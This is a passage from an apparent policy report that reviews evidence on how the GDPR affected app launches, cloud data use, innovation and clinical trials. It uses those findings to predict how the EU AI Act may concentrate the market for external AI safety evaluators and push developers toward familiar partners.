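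1. Without the general site, the reader would lose the four fifths of their interests that nobody else covers, worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. That is more than 1, so the reader accepts the request.
2. Without the celebrity site, the reader would lose only the extra quality on one fifth, worth 0.2 × (10 − 8) = 0.4. That is less than 1, so the reader would sooner leave, and the celebrity site has to manage without the data.
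3. Suppose a site that served all of a reader's interests would earn 10 from advertising with data and 5 without. The celebrity site serves a fifth of them, so its income falls from 2 to 1.
4. If it costs 1.5 to start the celebrity site, this was worthwhile before the rule and is not worthwhile after it.

The website data support the prediction that large firms gain market share, at least for a while. They don't support consent as the reason, since the market became more concentrated whether or not websites used consent tools, and the choices that mattered were businesses' choices of suppliers. Peukert and colleagues still think Google may have benefited because it can ask most internet users for consent once, for many products. The model's main claim is about firms that never start, which a study of existing suppliers can't include.

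### The market for testing AI models

For AI safety research, the closest equivalent of a website's supplier is an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Frontier developers have used such evaluators voluntarily for some years, and the Code of Practice now requires its signatories to use "adequately qualified" ones, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A developer that picks an unknown evaluator risks leaked secrets or tests that the regulator finds inadequate. An established evaluator reduces both risks, so developers may favour established evaluators, as websites favoured established suppliers in 2018.

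Nobody has tested this, but the market for AI safety testing already looks concentrated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, a handful of specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes did most of the dedicated safety testing, with probably only a few hundred full-time staff between them. The eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which coordinates standards among these organisations, are all in the United States or the United Kingdom. Many evaluators also specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models and SecureBio on biological risks, so a developer that needs a particular test may have very few evaluators to choose from.

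Several of the paper's many authors work for evaluators, so they have a stake in its recommendation of more auditing. But the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, agrees that there is a shortage. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) calls the field "relatively nascent" and says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, provides the best numbers. It traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166. The same outside evaluators recur from one developer to the next. Some receive money from the companies whose models they help evaluate, and a small group of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the remaining funding.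 The paper's abstract gives no concentration index for evaluators. System cards are also an incomplete record because, according to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

Most of this concentration predates the start of AI Act enforcement in August 2026, so the Act can't be its main cause. Developers decide who gets access to unreleased models, and testing is expensive. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports one evaluator's view that proper tests of a model's hacking ability would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Few university groups could pay this fixed cost.

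The AI Act could still make the market more concentrated, but the parallel with websites is imperfect. The GDPR pushed websites to share less data, so they dropped suppliers, whereas the Code of Practice increases demand for evaluators. Privacy compliance suppliers may be a better comparison, because they were the one category for which the GDPR created new customers. Their use more than doubled by December 2018, and the category's concentration index rose by 57%. However, TrustArc, the largest supplier before the GDPR, was not the one that gained. In the few cases where a website dropped either TrustArc or a competitor, it always dropped TrustArc. The category was also tiny, and the index left out newcomers, so the 57% is probably too high.

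Evaluators' limited capacity could also work against concentration. Brundage and colleagues doubt that existing evaluators could meet demand if every frontier developer wanted the most thorough audits. If established evaluators are fully booked, developers will have to try newer ones or do more of the testing themselves. Peukert and colleagues observed that the GDPR made sharing data within a company less risky than sharing it with outsiders. A developer worried about leaks has a similar reason to keep tests in-house where the rules allow.

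The AI Act will probably lead developers to give most of their sensitive pre-release testing to a few established evaluators, while newer and academic groups mostly study models that are already public. Support for this prediction is only moderate because the evidence for the mechanism comes from a different industry and mostly covers short periods. If the GDPR is a guide, the preference for established evaluators should be strongest around deadlines and the first fines, and weaken if the regulator does little enforcement.

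Researchers could check this by comparing system cards from before and after August 2026. They could calculate the index for the evaluators named in the cards and see which evaluators a developer keeps when it drops one. They would have to account for SB 315, an Illinois law that requires outside audits of frontier developers and could have the same effect.

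## Apps, cloud storage and new products

Investors and websites reacted to the GDPR within months, but fewer venture deals or website suppliers do not necessarily mean fewer products or higher costs. Other economists have looked for those effects more directly by measuring app launches, the data firms store and their sales from new products. These estimates come up often in policy debates, but all have weaknesses that the debates tend to leave out.

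### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Google publishes no full catalogue, so they started from a list of known apps, collected the "similar apps" the store suggested for each one, and repeated this until only new products turned up. They then looked up every app once a quarter.

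The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and about a third fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps disappeared in a normal quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Developers also launched 47.2% fewer apps after the GDPR. ITIF (2022) repeated the result as fact, saying that the law had forced more than a third of apps out of the market.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so few people will have missed them. The apps that developers never launched matter more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently could not predict which apps would succeed; if they could, a higher cost would have stopped only the failures. Whatever discouraged them therefore deprived users of good apps as well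 as bad ones.

Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. The figure depends on how easily one app can replace another, which they estimated at 0.36 on a scale where 1 means that all apps are interchangeable. With 47.2% fewer apps, the remaining 52.8% provide roughly 0.528^(1 − 0.36) = 0.66 of the original benefit in their model, a loss of about a third. The estimate assumes that the GDPR caused the entire fall in new apps.

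That assumption is hard to test because the study has no control group. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries chosen for their distance from the EU in culture or language, including India, Japan and Russia, the share was between 37.7% and 50%. The GDPR may have affected apps worldwide, or something else may have been removing apps everywhere.

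In *Response*, a reply on a University of Oxford website, Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue that the other cause was Google. Google had let old apps pile up for ten years. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and around the same time it improved the software that detects clones and other low-quality apps. The timing of the exits partly supports their argument. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, and at least half a million by the end of April. The number then held steady for a month before another 750,000 disappeared between 19 May and October. So at least 40% of the decline came well before the GDPR's start date.

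They also point out that Apple's App Store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, and had lost nearly as many in the period before. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the GDPR may have mainly driven out neglected apps, and most of those had probably left Apple's store already. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once.

The case for a purge has gaps too. Going by their titles, two of the articles that Kollnig and Binns cite describe the new technical standard as a rule for "new and updated apps" that began in late 2018, after most of the exits. Janßen and colleagues had considered some of Google's other clean-ups and thought they came too early or too late to explain the exits. They found that 29.7% of apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the rest. A privacy law could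 have caused this difference, but so could Google's removal of apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Apps that left the German version of the store also left the versions for countries outside the EU, which is odd if their developers only wanted to escape an EU law.

The fall in new apps is stronger evidence because it also happened on Apple's store. By late 2018, developers were launching about half as many apps a quarter on each platform as in early 2017, and a purge by Google can't explain the drop on Apple's. However, the decline began in the second half of 2017. Developers may have held back because they knew the GDPR was coming, but a market that was filling up would show the same pattern. On Google's store, launches also kept falling, from about 100,000 a quarter after the GDPR to about 60,000 in 2020.

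The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether. The GDPR therefore led developers to remove some apps and not launch others, but "a third of all apps" is not a reliable estimate of its effect, and the 47% fall in new apps is best treated as an upper limit.

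### From cloud storage to the cost of data

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, had access to the records of a large cloud provider, a company that rents out storage and computing power over the internet. They compared about 16,000 EU firms with a similar number of US firms in the same industries. In the second year after the GDPR, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the US trend. (These are coefficients on logarithms that the economists read directly as percentages. With the conversion used for the venture capital estimates, the falls are 23% and 14%.)

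Martin and von Grafenstein note that European demand for cloud services quadrupled between mid-2018 and mid-2022. European firms fell behind American ones because American demand grew faster, not because they deleted a quarter of their data.

The best-known result of the study is that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%. Nobody observed this cost. Demirer and colleagues inferred it from the mix of storage and computing that firms bought:

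1. A firm needs both storage and computing, and chooses the cheapest mix. Before the GDPR, prices changed at different rates in different data centres, which showed how firms respond to price. When storage became 10% more expensive relative to computing, they used only 3% to 4% more computing per gigabyte stored. (The elasticity of substitution, which measures this response, was between 0.32 and 0.44.)
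2. After the GDPR, EU firms began to use more computing per gigabyte, compared with US firms in the same industry. Changes in cloud prices do not explain this.
3. The economists therefore assume that data had acquired an extra cost that does not appear on the cloud provider's bill, such as better security, staff time for handling deletion requests, and the risk of a fine.
4. They calculate how large this hidden cost must have been to change the mix as much as it did.

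Suppose that computing per gigabyte rose by 8% and the elasticity is 0.4. The cost of data must then have risen by 1.08^(1/0.4) − 1 = 21%. Because firms respond so weakly to price, even a small shift in the mix of computing and data implies a large hidden cost. The result is sensitive to the elasticity, and with 0.3 instead of 0.4, the same 8% would imply a rise of 29%.

In the original version of February 2024, Demirer and colleagues put the average increase at 20%. In the revised version of February 2026 it is 22.4%. The revision also shows how little this adds to a firm's total costs:

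| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Data and computing as a share of all costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in total production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Firms spend over three times as much on computing as on data, and most spend far more on staff and equipment than on either. The increase still adds up to €18.1 billion a year across EU firms in these industries. The estimate covers only costs that grow with the amount of data, so it leaves out fixed costs, such as setting up a compliance system, and the value of projects that firms gave up.

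### Objections to the cloud study

Martin and von Grafenstein reject both the 20% figure and the claim that the GDPR caused the gap in cloud use. They have no reason to play down the GDPR's costs, since they conclude that it has harmed innovation overall.

Martin and von Grafenstein first object that the GDPR covers computing on personal data as well as storing it, so there is no reason to think it made storage more expensive relative to computing. Demirer and colleagues reply in the revised version that their estimate would then be too low. If the GDPR raised the cost of data by 30% and the cost of computing by 10%, the estimate would be only 1.3/1.1 − 1 = 18%. If it raised both equally, the estimate would be zero. The reply is correct within the model, but Martin and von Grafenstein also doubt the model. They think that firms mostly leave data unused because they believe the law forbids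 a use or can't tell whether it does, and that a gradual rise in price describes this poorly.

Manufacturers had the largest declines, 40% in storage and 32% in computing (33% and 28% after conversion). Martin and von Grafenstein find this implausible because software and service companies handle more personal data. Demirer and colleagues reply that manufacturers hold plenty of data on staff and customers. They add that storage and computing are especially hard to separate in manufacturing, so firms cut both when data becomes more expensive.

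But the study's own figures can't produce cuts of this size. For a manufacturer whose output stays the same, the model's formulas give a change in storage, in logarithms, of about

−0.32 × (0.142 − 0.024) − 0.17 × 0.97 × 0.024 ≈ −0.04

The first part is the shift from storage to computing, and the second is the shift from data and computing to other inputs, such as labour. In the model, storage should therefore fall by about 4% and computing should hardly change. Most of the measured fall must have come from something outside the model. Firms may have abandoned whole projects because of the GDPR, or European and American manufacturers may have diverged for unrelated reasons.

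One such reason is the surge of AI investment in the United States after 2018, which is also a problem for the venture capital studies. The gap in cloud use widened steadily over two years, which could mean that firms were slow to comply or that an American boom was accelerating. Parallel trends before 2018 do not rule out the second explanation. A better test is whether firms cut storage more in countries with strict regulators. Storage fell by 6.3 percentage points more in the stricter countries, but the difference was not statistically significant.

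EU firms had not just moved their data to other cloud providers or their own servers, since the results were similar for firms that used no other provider and for startups, which rarely own servers. The GDPR probably slowed the growth of data use in Europe, but the 26% may include much of the American boom, and the reliability of the 22% depends on the model used to estimate it.

### New products

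Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022), in *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation*, used the German part of a regular EU innovation survey. In the 2019 survey, 35% of firms reported that data protection law had hindered their innovation in 2018, 4.7% reported that it had helped, and the rest reported no effect. The economists then used difference-in-differences, with data up to 2020, to compare firms that had reported an effect with firms that had not.

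The affected firms shifted toward incremental innovation but did not innovate less. Martin and von Grafenstein report that sales from incremental innovations, which are new to the firm but not to the market, rose by 1.8%. Sales from radical innovations, which are new to the market, fell by 0.9%.

Blind and colleagues see some support here for the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed regulation can push firms to make profitable improvements. A company that has to reorganise its data may notice ways to improve its products. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms reworked existing products to make them legal, then reported the new versions as innovations. The firms' own opinions fit this explanation better. Even those that said the GDPR had hindered them had 1.6% more sales from incremental innovations and 1.2% less from radical ones, and they evidently did not think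 the gain made up for the loss. A later study by Frey and Presidente also fits this explanation, as it found that patents for privacy technology increased after the GDPR while the total number of patents did not change.

The effects are small. The comparison also groups firms by their own answers, and firms that innovate were more likely to report an effect. If those firms were already moving towards safer products for other reasons, the method would wrongly attribute the change to the GDPR.

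Firms reported much more harm in surveys by Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry. In 2019, 14% of firms said that the GDPR had made an innovation project fail or stopped them from trying one in the past year. Since 2020, the share has been between 56% and 100%. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that the effects took time to appear. The share could also have jumped so much within a year because different firms answered or because they understood the question differently. The surveys don't measure how much the lost projects were worth.

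### Profits, and firms that gained

An early version of Frey and Presidente's work, which Blind and colleagues cite, looked at firms with European customers and found that data protection rules reduced their sales by 2% and their profits by 8%. The second number sounds worse than it is, because profits are a small part of sales. Take a firm with sales of €100 million and costs of €90 million. After the law, its sales are €98 million and its profit is €9.2 million. If costs had fallen in line with sales, the profit would have been €9.8 million. The extra cost is therefore €0.6 million, or 0.6% of the original sales, which is close to the cloud study's estimate for software firms. (The 10% profit margin is invented, and a different margin would change the result.)

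Some firms may have benefited from the GDPR. Cao and Kretschmer studied large US financial companies five years after the law took effect, measuring each company's exposure to it by the company's share of the European market. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's summary, the more exposed companies had invested more in AI and machine learning, introduced more AI products that raised revenue, and increased their operating income more.

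The proposed mechanism is plausible. To use AI well, a bank has to know what data it holds, store it in consistent formats and control who can use it. The GDPR requires much of the same work, which companies otherwise tend to put off because it is expensive and disruptive.

But the sample was only 11 companies, so one or two unusual banks could produce the whole pattern. A bank with a large European business may also already be more international and better at technology. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that these companies were in an unusually good position because they could use the GDPR to overcome internal resistance and then use the cleaned-up data under looser American rules.

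Evidence of the same benefit elsewhere is weaker. In the German survey, 14.7% of telecommunications and IT firms said data protection law had helped them innovate, about three times the average, although 35.4% said it had hindered them. Other German surveys found that some firms became more efficient after reorganising their data, but most still judged the GDPR negatively. Compliance work can help an organisation that has a lot of neglected data and the staff to make use of it. A three-person lab that already knows what is in its one dataset has much less to gain.

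### Do small organisations pay more?

The cloud study has the most detailed figures on this. Demirer and colleagues divided the EU firms in each industry into five equal groups by number of employees and estimated the rise in the cost of data for each:

| Firm size | Rise in the cost of data |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 29% |
| Second | 27% |
| Middle | 23% |
| Fourth | 19% |
| Largest fifth | 14% |

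The increase was about twice as large for the smallest firms as for the largest. The table shows costs per unit of data, so this difference is not simply due to large firms having more data. The table also excludes fixed costs, which burden small organisations most, so the true difference is probably larger.

These estimates share the weaknesses of the 22% average, and they also adjust only for trends in each industry, not for trends specific to small firms. If small firms were moving from storage to computing faster than large ones for some other reason, the model would count this as a cost of the GDPR. The sample also leaves out multinationals and any firm that was not yet a regular customer of the provider in mid-2016, so it can't show what the GDPR cost the newest companies.

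Other evidence also mostly suggests that the GDPR hurt smaller firms more. According to Blind and colleagues, a 2020 study by Koski and Valmari found that the GDPR reduced profit margins in the EU compared with the United States, and that small and medium-sized firms suffered more. Johnson draws the same conclusion about smaller firms from the wider literature. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest. The largest companies' cost is about 41 times as high, but their revenue is usually far more than 41 times that of a small company. However, the two figures come from different surveys, which covered different kinds of firms.

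The German innovation survey is the main exception. Firms with at least 1,000 employees were the most likely to say that data protection law had hindered their innovation, while 32.9% of firms with five to nine employees said so. Blind and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that small firms suffer most. However, firms reported whether the law had hindered them, not how much. A company with fifty projects is more likely than a company with two to have had trouble with at least one, even if the trouble affected a smaller share of its work. Blind and colleagues also found that larger and older firms gained more sales from incremental innovation, so larger firms seem to get more of the benefits as well.

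The evidence that the GDPR cost small firms proportionally more is therefore fairly strong, though the two-to-one ratio is much less certain. Any AI Act duty that applies to small safety labs should also cost them proportionally more, because the likely reasons, fixed costs and a lack of specialists, are not specific to data protection. None of these studies measured universities or nonprofits, so this prediction extrapolates from firms to labs.

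The app study suggests that compliance burdens could matter for research because researchers, like app developers, often can't tell in advance which of their projects will prove important. If these burdens lead small groups to drop projects before starting them, the groups will probably drop some of the most valuable ones.

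## Clinical trials and drug research

The studies so far cover companies' products, suppliers and investors, but none measures scientific research. Drug companies' clinical trials come closer because they are research projects that depend on sensitive personal data, which several organisations usually have to share. These include the sponsor (the company responsible for the trial), the hospitals that treat the patients (the trial's "sites"), and often a second company that contributes a drug or expertise. Public registries list new trials and their locations, so economists can count them.

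### Fewer and slower trials

The most useful study is a working paper by Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao, *Data Privacy Regulation and Innovation* (2025). They used difference-in-differences to compare drug companies by how much they had relied on EU trial sites before the GDPR, rather than comparing Europe with America. An American company that had run half its trials in German and Polish hospitals would count as highly exposed, while one that had tested its drugs only in Texas would not. Companies from the same country can therefore appear on both sides of the comparison, so a purely American boom would distort the results less than in the venture capital studies.

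The most exposed companies ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials after the GDPR took effect, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*, a summary from Kao's university. Phase II trials test whether a drug works, usually in no more than a few hundred patients. The drop was immediate and lasting. Exposed companies also enrolled fewer patients, studied fewer diseases and used fewer sites in the EU. Their trials took longer and were less likely to be completed. This suggests that the GDPR did more than discourage the weakest projects, since dropping only those should have made the remaining trials more likely to finish.

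The 18% estimate could be too low, because less exposed companies with a few European sites also had to comply, or too high, because some of them may have picked up projects that exposed companies dropped. Companies with many European sites were also more affected by other events at European hospitals, such as the pandemic in 2020 and new EU rules for clinical trials in 2022. Those events can't explain a fall that began in 2018, but they could partly explain why it lasted.

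### Old partners instead of new ones

Kang and Kao also studied trials that companies run together. According to their abstract for a January 2026 American Economic Association session, *The Economics of Pharmaceutical and Medical Innovation*, collaborative trials declined overall because companies formed fewer new partnerships, but collaborations with existing partners rose modestly.

The difference between old and new partners is more informative than the fall in trials. If the GDPR had only made all trials more expensive, companies should have cut back with both. Something must have made new partners less attractive compared with old ones.

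The GDPR's rules on joint liability are a likely reason, and may also have led websites to prefer large suppliers. If two organisations are "joint controllers" and share responsibility for harm to a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from either, which then has to recover the other's share. Trials often fall under these rules. According to *Harmonizing Data Protection Practices Under Germany's New Standard Contractual Clauses for CTAs*, a legal briefing from HLC, Germany's standard trial contracts have designated the sponsor and the trial site as joint controllers since December 2025, unless the parties explicitly agree otherwise.

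An invented example shows how this can change a company's choice of partner. A new partner offers a slightly better project than a known one, but the company has to vet the new partner and negotiate a contract. The company also thinks the new partner has a 3% chance of causing a data breach, compared with 1% for the known one. A stricter law then raises the cost of a breach from €1 million to €5 million and triples the cost of vetting.

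| € thousand | New partner, before | Known partner, before | New partner, after | Known partner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Vetting and contract | −20 | 0 | −60 | 0 |
| Expected cost of a breach | −30 | −10 | −150 | −50 |
| Net value | **950** | **890** | **790** | **850** |

Both projects are still worth doing, but the company now chooses the weaker one because it knows the partner. The new partner loses the work because the company can't tell how careful it is with data, even though it may be just as careful as the old one.

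This hurts young firms most because they have few existing partners, so almost every collaboration they seek is new. In a conference abstract, Kang and Kao attribute the decline in collaborations to younger firms.

Accounts of their results conflict on whether small firms also lost more. The conference abstract reports "little variation by firm size", while UCLA Anderson Review reports that collaborations fell only slightly at large firms but significantly at small ones. A newer abstract, which Folta, Feldman and Dutta (2026) circulated for their *Entrepreneurship and Innovation Policy Research virtual seminar*, confirms the shift to existing collaborators but mentions neither age nor size. The first two accounts may describe different drafts. Both could also be roughly right, since young firms tend to be small and a simple split by size would show small firms losing more even if age was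 the real reason. Until this is settled, the finding on young firms is safer to use.

The liability explanation is also an inference. In the seminar abstract, Kang and Kao refer to compliance costs and "coordination challenges", and vetting costs alone could produce the same pattern. But other organisations behaved similarly after the GDPR. Websites mostly kept Google when they dropped a supplier, and Jin and colleagues found that venture deals in exposed industries had lead investors closer to the startup. Avoiding unfamiliar partners is therefore one of the better-supported effects of the GDPR, though nobody has isolated the cause.

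### A 39% fall in research spending?

*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025), a study from the Finnish economic research institute ETLA, reports a much larger effect. It followed 390 drug and biotechnology companies from 2013 to 2023, all from lists of the world's and the EU's largest corporate research spenders. The study treated companies headquartered in the EU, the wider European Economic Area, the UK, Japan or South Korea as affected by a strict privacy law. The control group was 90% American.

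The laws started in different years: 2018 in Europe, 2020 in South Korea and 2022 in Japan. Such staggered timing, which studies of the GDPR alone lack, normally helps to rule out other events of a single year. Koski measured each company's spending relative to the year before its own country's law took effect. Converted from logarithms, the estimated effects are:

| Years after the law | All firms | Small and medium-sized | Large | Domestic only | Multinational |
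|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8% | +22% | −4% | +11% | +4% |
| 1 | −10% | −4% | −16% | −23% | −4% |
| 2 | +2% | +6% | −2% | −29% | +17% |
| 3 | −24% | −46% | −5% | −43% | −18% |
| 4 | −39% | −50% | −28% | −63% | −27% |

Koski concludes that privacy laws substantially reduce research spending, especially at small firms and at firms without foreign affiliates, which can't move work abroad. The 39% figure soon entered the policy debate. ITIF's *The Relationship Between Data Protection Regulation and Biopharmaceutical R&D* (2025) draws on the study to argue that governments should support technologies that protect privacy.

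Koski describes the decline as growing from the first year, but no estimate before the third year is statistically significant, and the second-year estimate is slightly positive. Kang and Kao found that trials fell immediately. The two results could be compatible, since companies keep paying for trials they have already started. Koski also suggests that the 2020 court ruling on data transfers to the United States made the effect worse.

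The staggered timing of the laws doesn't make the 39% figure, which is the estimate for the fourth year, more reliable. The data end in 2023, three years after the South Korean law and one year after the Japanese law, so that estimate comes entirely from European companies. It compares them with a mostly American group in 2022, after the pandemic had disrupted the drug industry and American biotechnology companies had raised record sums from investors in 2020 and 2021. Koski found no fall in industries such as food and cars, which makes a general European slump an unlikely explanation, but this check can't detect a boom limited to American biotechnology.

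The numbers are also hard to reconcile with drug companies' spending on trials. Koski cites an industry survey in which clinical trials made up 48% of private research spending. If European companies had cut trial spending by 18%, in line with Kang and Kao's result, their total research spending would have fallen by about 9% (0.18 × 0.48). To cut the total by 39% through trials alone, they would have had to cut trial spending by about 80%. Clinical development, more broadly defined, accounts for 75–80% of spending, and they would have had to cut it by about half to produce the same fall.

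Industry totals that Koski quotes also suggest that the 39% estimate is too high. Between 2010 and 2022, spending on drug research rose by 68% in Europe, from €27.9 billion to €47.0 billion, and by 85% in the United States. If the GDPR had reduced the European total by 39%, Europe would have spent about €77 billion in 2022 without it, an increase of 175% since 2010 and twice the American growth rate. If European spending had grown as fast as American spending, it would have reached €51.7 billion. Actual spending was about 9% below that, from all causes. The comparison is rough because the totals give large companies more weight and count research done in Europe, whoever pays for it, while Koski counts European companies' research worldwide. But even Koski's 28% estimate for large companies implies that European spending would have grown by 134% without the GDPR.

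Several features of the data could have inflated the estimate:

- The list of the EU's top 1,000 spenders includes companies with much smaller budgets than the global list of 2,500. An American company that cuts its research sharply may drop out of the data, while an EU company that makes the same cut stays in. The average company appears in only 6.5 of the 11 years, so many do enter or leave.
- Koski matched companies on sales, profits and staff, but the matched American and other control companies still spent almost twice as much on research as the affected ones (€175 million against €92 million). The two groups may have been at different stages of growth.
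- The amounts are in euros, and the dollar was about 12% stronger against the euro at the end of 2022 than at the end of 2017. Unless Koski used a constant exchange rate, this alone would make American spending appear to grow faster. Koski's adjustment for sales would remove only part of the difference.

One weakness biases the results in the opposite direction, because American companies that run trials in Germany count as unaffected even though they have to comply with the GDPR. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) describes this spillover problem as a concern in most GDPR studies.

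The differences between types of company are uncertain. For domestic companies, the 95% confidence interval in the fourth year runs from a fall of 23% to a fall of 82%. The gap between small and large companies is not statistically significant in a rough check that treats the two estimates as independent, which they aren't quite. Even the "small" companies are among the largest research spenders in the world or the EU, so they are a poor guide to the effects on a three-person lab.

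Privacy law probably reduced drug research spending in Europe, but 39% is not a credible estimate of the reduction. A figure nearer 10% would fit the other evidence better, though it would still include some effects of the pandemic.

### A design that fails

Europe's share of commercial clinical trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, according to figures Koski quotes. The GDPR is also often said to have driven trials out of Europe, but a share can fall just because other regions grow, and Chinese spending on drug research rose more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2022.

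Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022), in *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California*, tried to show that the laws had caused trials to move. They counted 249,387 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry, between January 2011 and July 2021, and divided countries into those with and without strong data protection. After May 2018, the number of Phase I and II trials in countries without strong protection rose faster than its earlier trend. The paper's title links the laws to "a move of clinical trials to countries with fewer data protections".

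If trials had moved, the countries they left should have lost some. On ClinicalTrials.gov, neither the GDPR countries nor the United States showed a significant change. If Europe runs 100 trials both before and after a law, while Turkey goes from 50 to 60, the ten extra trials may be new ones that would never have taken place in Europe. Yom-Tov and Ofran compared each group of countries only with its own past, so their results don't show whether trials relocated or new ones were added. They also checked a World Health Organization registry, where the number of Phase II trials fell in GDPR countries, but the number of Phase III trials fell in every group, including countries without such laws.

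The grouping of countries is an even bigger problem. Yom-Tov and Ofran counted the whole United States as a data protection country because California had passed a privacy law. They used May 2018 as the starting date for every country, but California's law took effect only in January 2020. Koski used the United States as the main example of a country without such a law. The same American trials are therefore in the affected group in one study and the unaffected group in the other, and both studies report that privacy laws harmed research. Yom-Tov and Ofran also counted Japan and South Korea as data protection countries, and these had the largest declines. According to Koski, Japan's main GDPR-style reform came in April 2022, after Yom-Tov and Ofran's data end.

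The last 16 months of data also fall during the pandemic. Yom-Tov and Ofran repeated some of their counts without Covid-19 trials, but lockdowns delayed trials of unrelated drugs too, more in some countries than in others. Yom-Tov and Ofran acknowledge that they can't prove the laws caused the change.

One of their results does fit the partnership findings. The number of trials spanning both groups of countries increased by only 2%, compared with 13% for trials within one group, which may be because sharing patient data across a legal border became less attractive. However, Koski reports that the share of new European trials conducted in several countries rose from 29% to 35% between 2013 and 2023, so this evidence is weak too.

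### When AI developers would avoid new safety groups

Frontier developers would repeat drug companies' behaviour in AI safety research only if working with an outside group exposed them to legal risk that they would not face alone. Research that needs real users' conversations already creates this risk, because a developer and an outside group that plan the research together may be joint controllers, just like a drug company and a hospital.

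Many safety tests use no personal data, so any legal risk from them would have to come from the AI Act. But the Act places the main duties for a model on its provider, so a developer has less reason to fear liability for a testing partner's violations. Partners could still leak secrets or test inadequately, but fear of liability is likely to deter partnerships less than it does in clinical trials, unless regulators or courts start to hold developers responsible for what their testers do.

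For developers to favor established groups over newcomers, they must also find newcomers hard to judge. That is probably true of a group with no published work, but less so of a new group whose founders came from a well-known lab or evaluator. Finally, the established groups must have time to do the work. Drug companies could turn to existing partners, but established AI evaluators are already short of staff.

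If these conditions hold, new safety groups should find it harder to get a first collaboration with a frontier developer, while groups that already have one should keep getting more. A group's age should matter more than its size. The total number of collaborations may not fall as it did in drug research, because the Code of Practice requires developers to use outside evaluators in some cases. The evidence that legal risk leads companies to favour familiar partners is moderately strong, but nobody has tested the prediction for AI. Researchers could test it by counting how many of the outside groups that developers work with each year are first-time partners.

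Policy could weaken the effect. Germany's standard contracts are meant to replace practices that vary between trial sites, which should make new partnerships cheaper to set up. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would clarify the data protection rules for trials, according to *Clinical Trial Regulation* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. For AI safety, the equivalents would be a standard agreement for access to models and a trusted way to accredit new evaluators. The invented example suggests that both may be necessary. If a standard contract cut the cost of vetting back to €20,000, the new partner's project would be worth €830,000, still less than the known partner's €850,000. If accreditation also lowered the company's estimate of the risk of a breach from 3% to 2%, the new partner's project would be worth €880,000, and the company would choose it again.

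## Academic access to health records

A drug company can spread its legal costs over a large trial budget, but a university group studying existing patient records often has a small grant and depends on a hospital or an authority to release the data. The GDPR has special provisions to protect such research. How well they have worked matters for AI safety research because the AI Act also relies on exemptions to spare researchers.

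The evidence here is weaker than for commercial trials. Some of it is causal, comparing what happened with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the GDPR. Most is descriptive, showing a change without isolating its cause, or anecdotal, reporting individual cases.

### What the GDPR relaxes

For research, three provisions relax the GDPR's usual rules, including those on purpose limitation and special categories of data:

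| Provision | What it relaxes | What it leaves to national law |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b) | Treats research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data | Rules on medical secrecy and on who may see a hospital's records |
| Article 9(2)(j) | Lifts the ban on using health data and other special categories when research needs them | The exception works only on the basis of an EU or national law |
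| Article 89 | Allows exemptions from people's rights to see or correct their data, restrict its use or object to it | Whether to grant these exemptions, unless EU law does so |

Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. Pseudonymised records generally still count as personal data, so the rest of the GDPR applies to them.

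These provisions allow a hospital to share its records with researchers but don't require it to. Countries can also add their own conditions for health data. Finnish law accepts the public interest as a legal basis for research. Irish rules required explicit consent or the approval of a special committee even for reviews of old patient charts, according to *Using administrative health data for palliative and end of life care research*. The protocol for a European registry of a very rare cancer, *The observational EURACAN prospective clinical registry dedicated to epithelioid hemangioendothelioma*, has each hospital follow its own country's law. A study in several countries may therefore need a separate legal analysis of the same exemption for each country.

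### Permit counts in Finland

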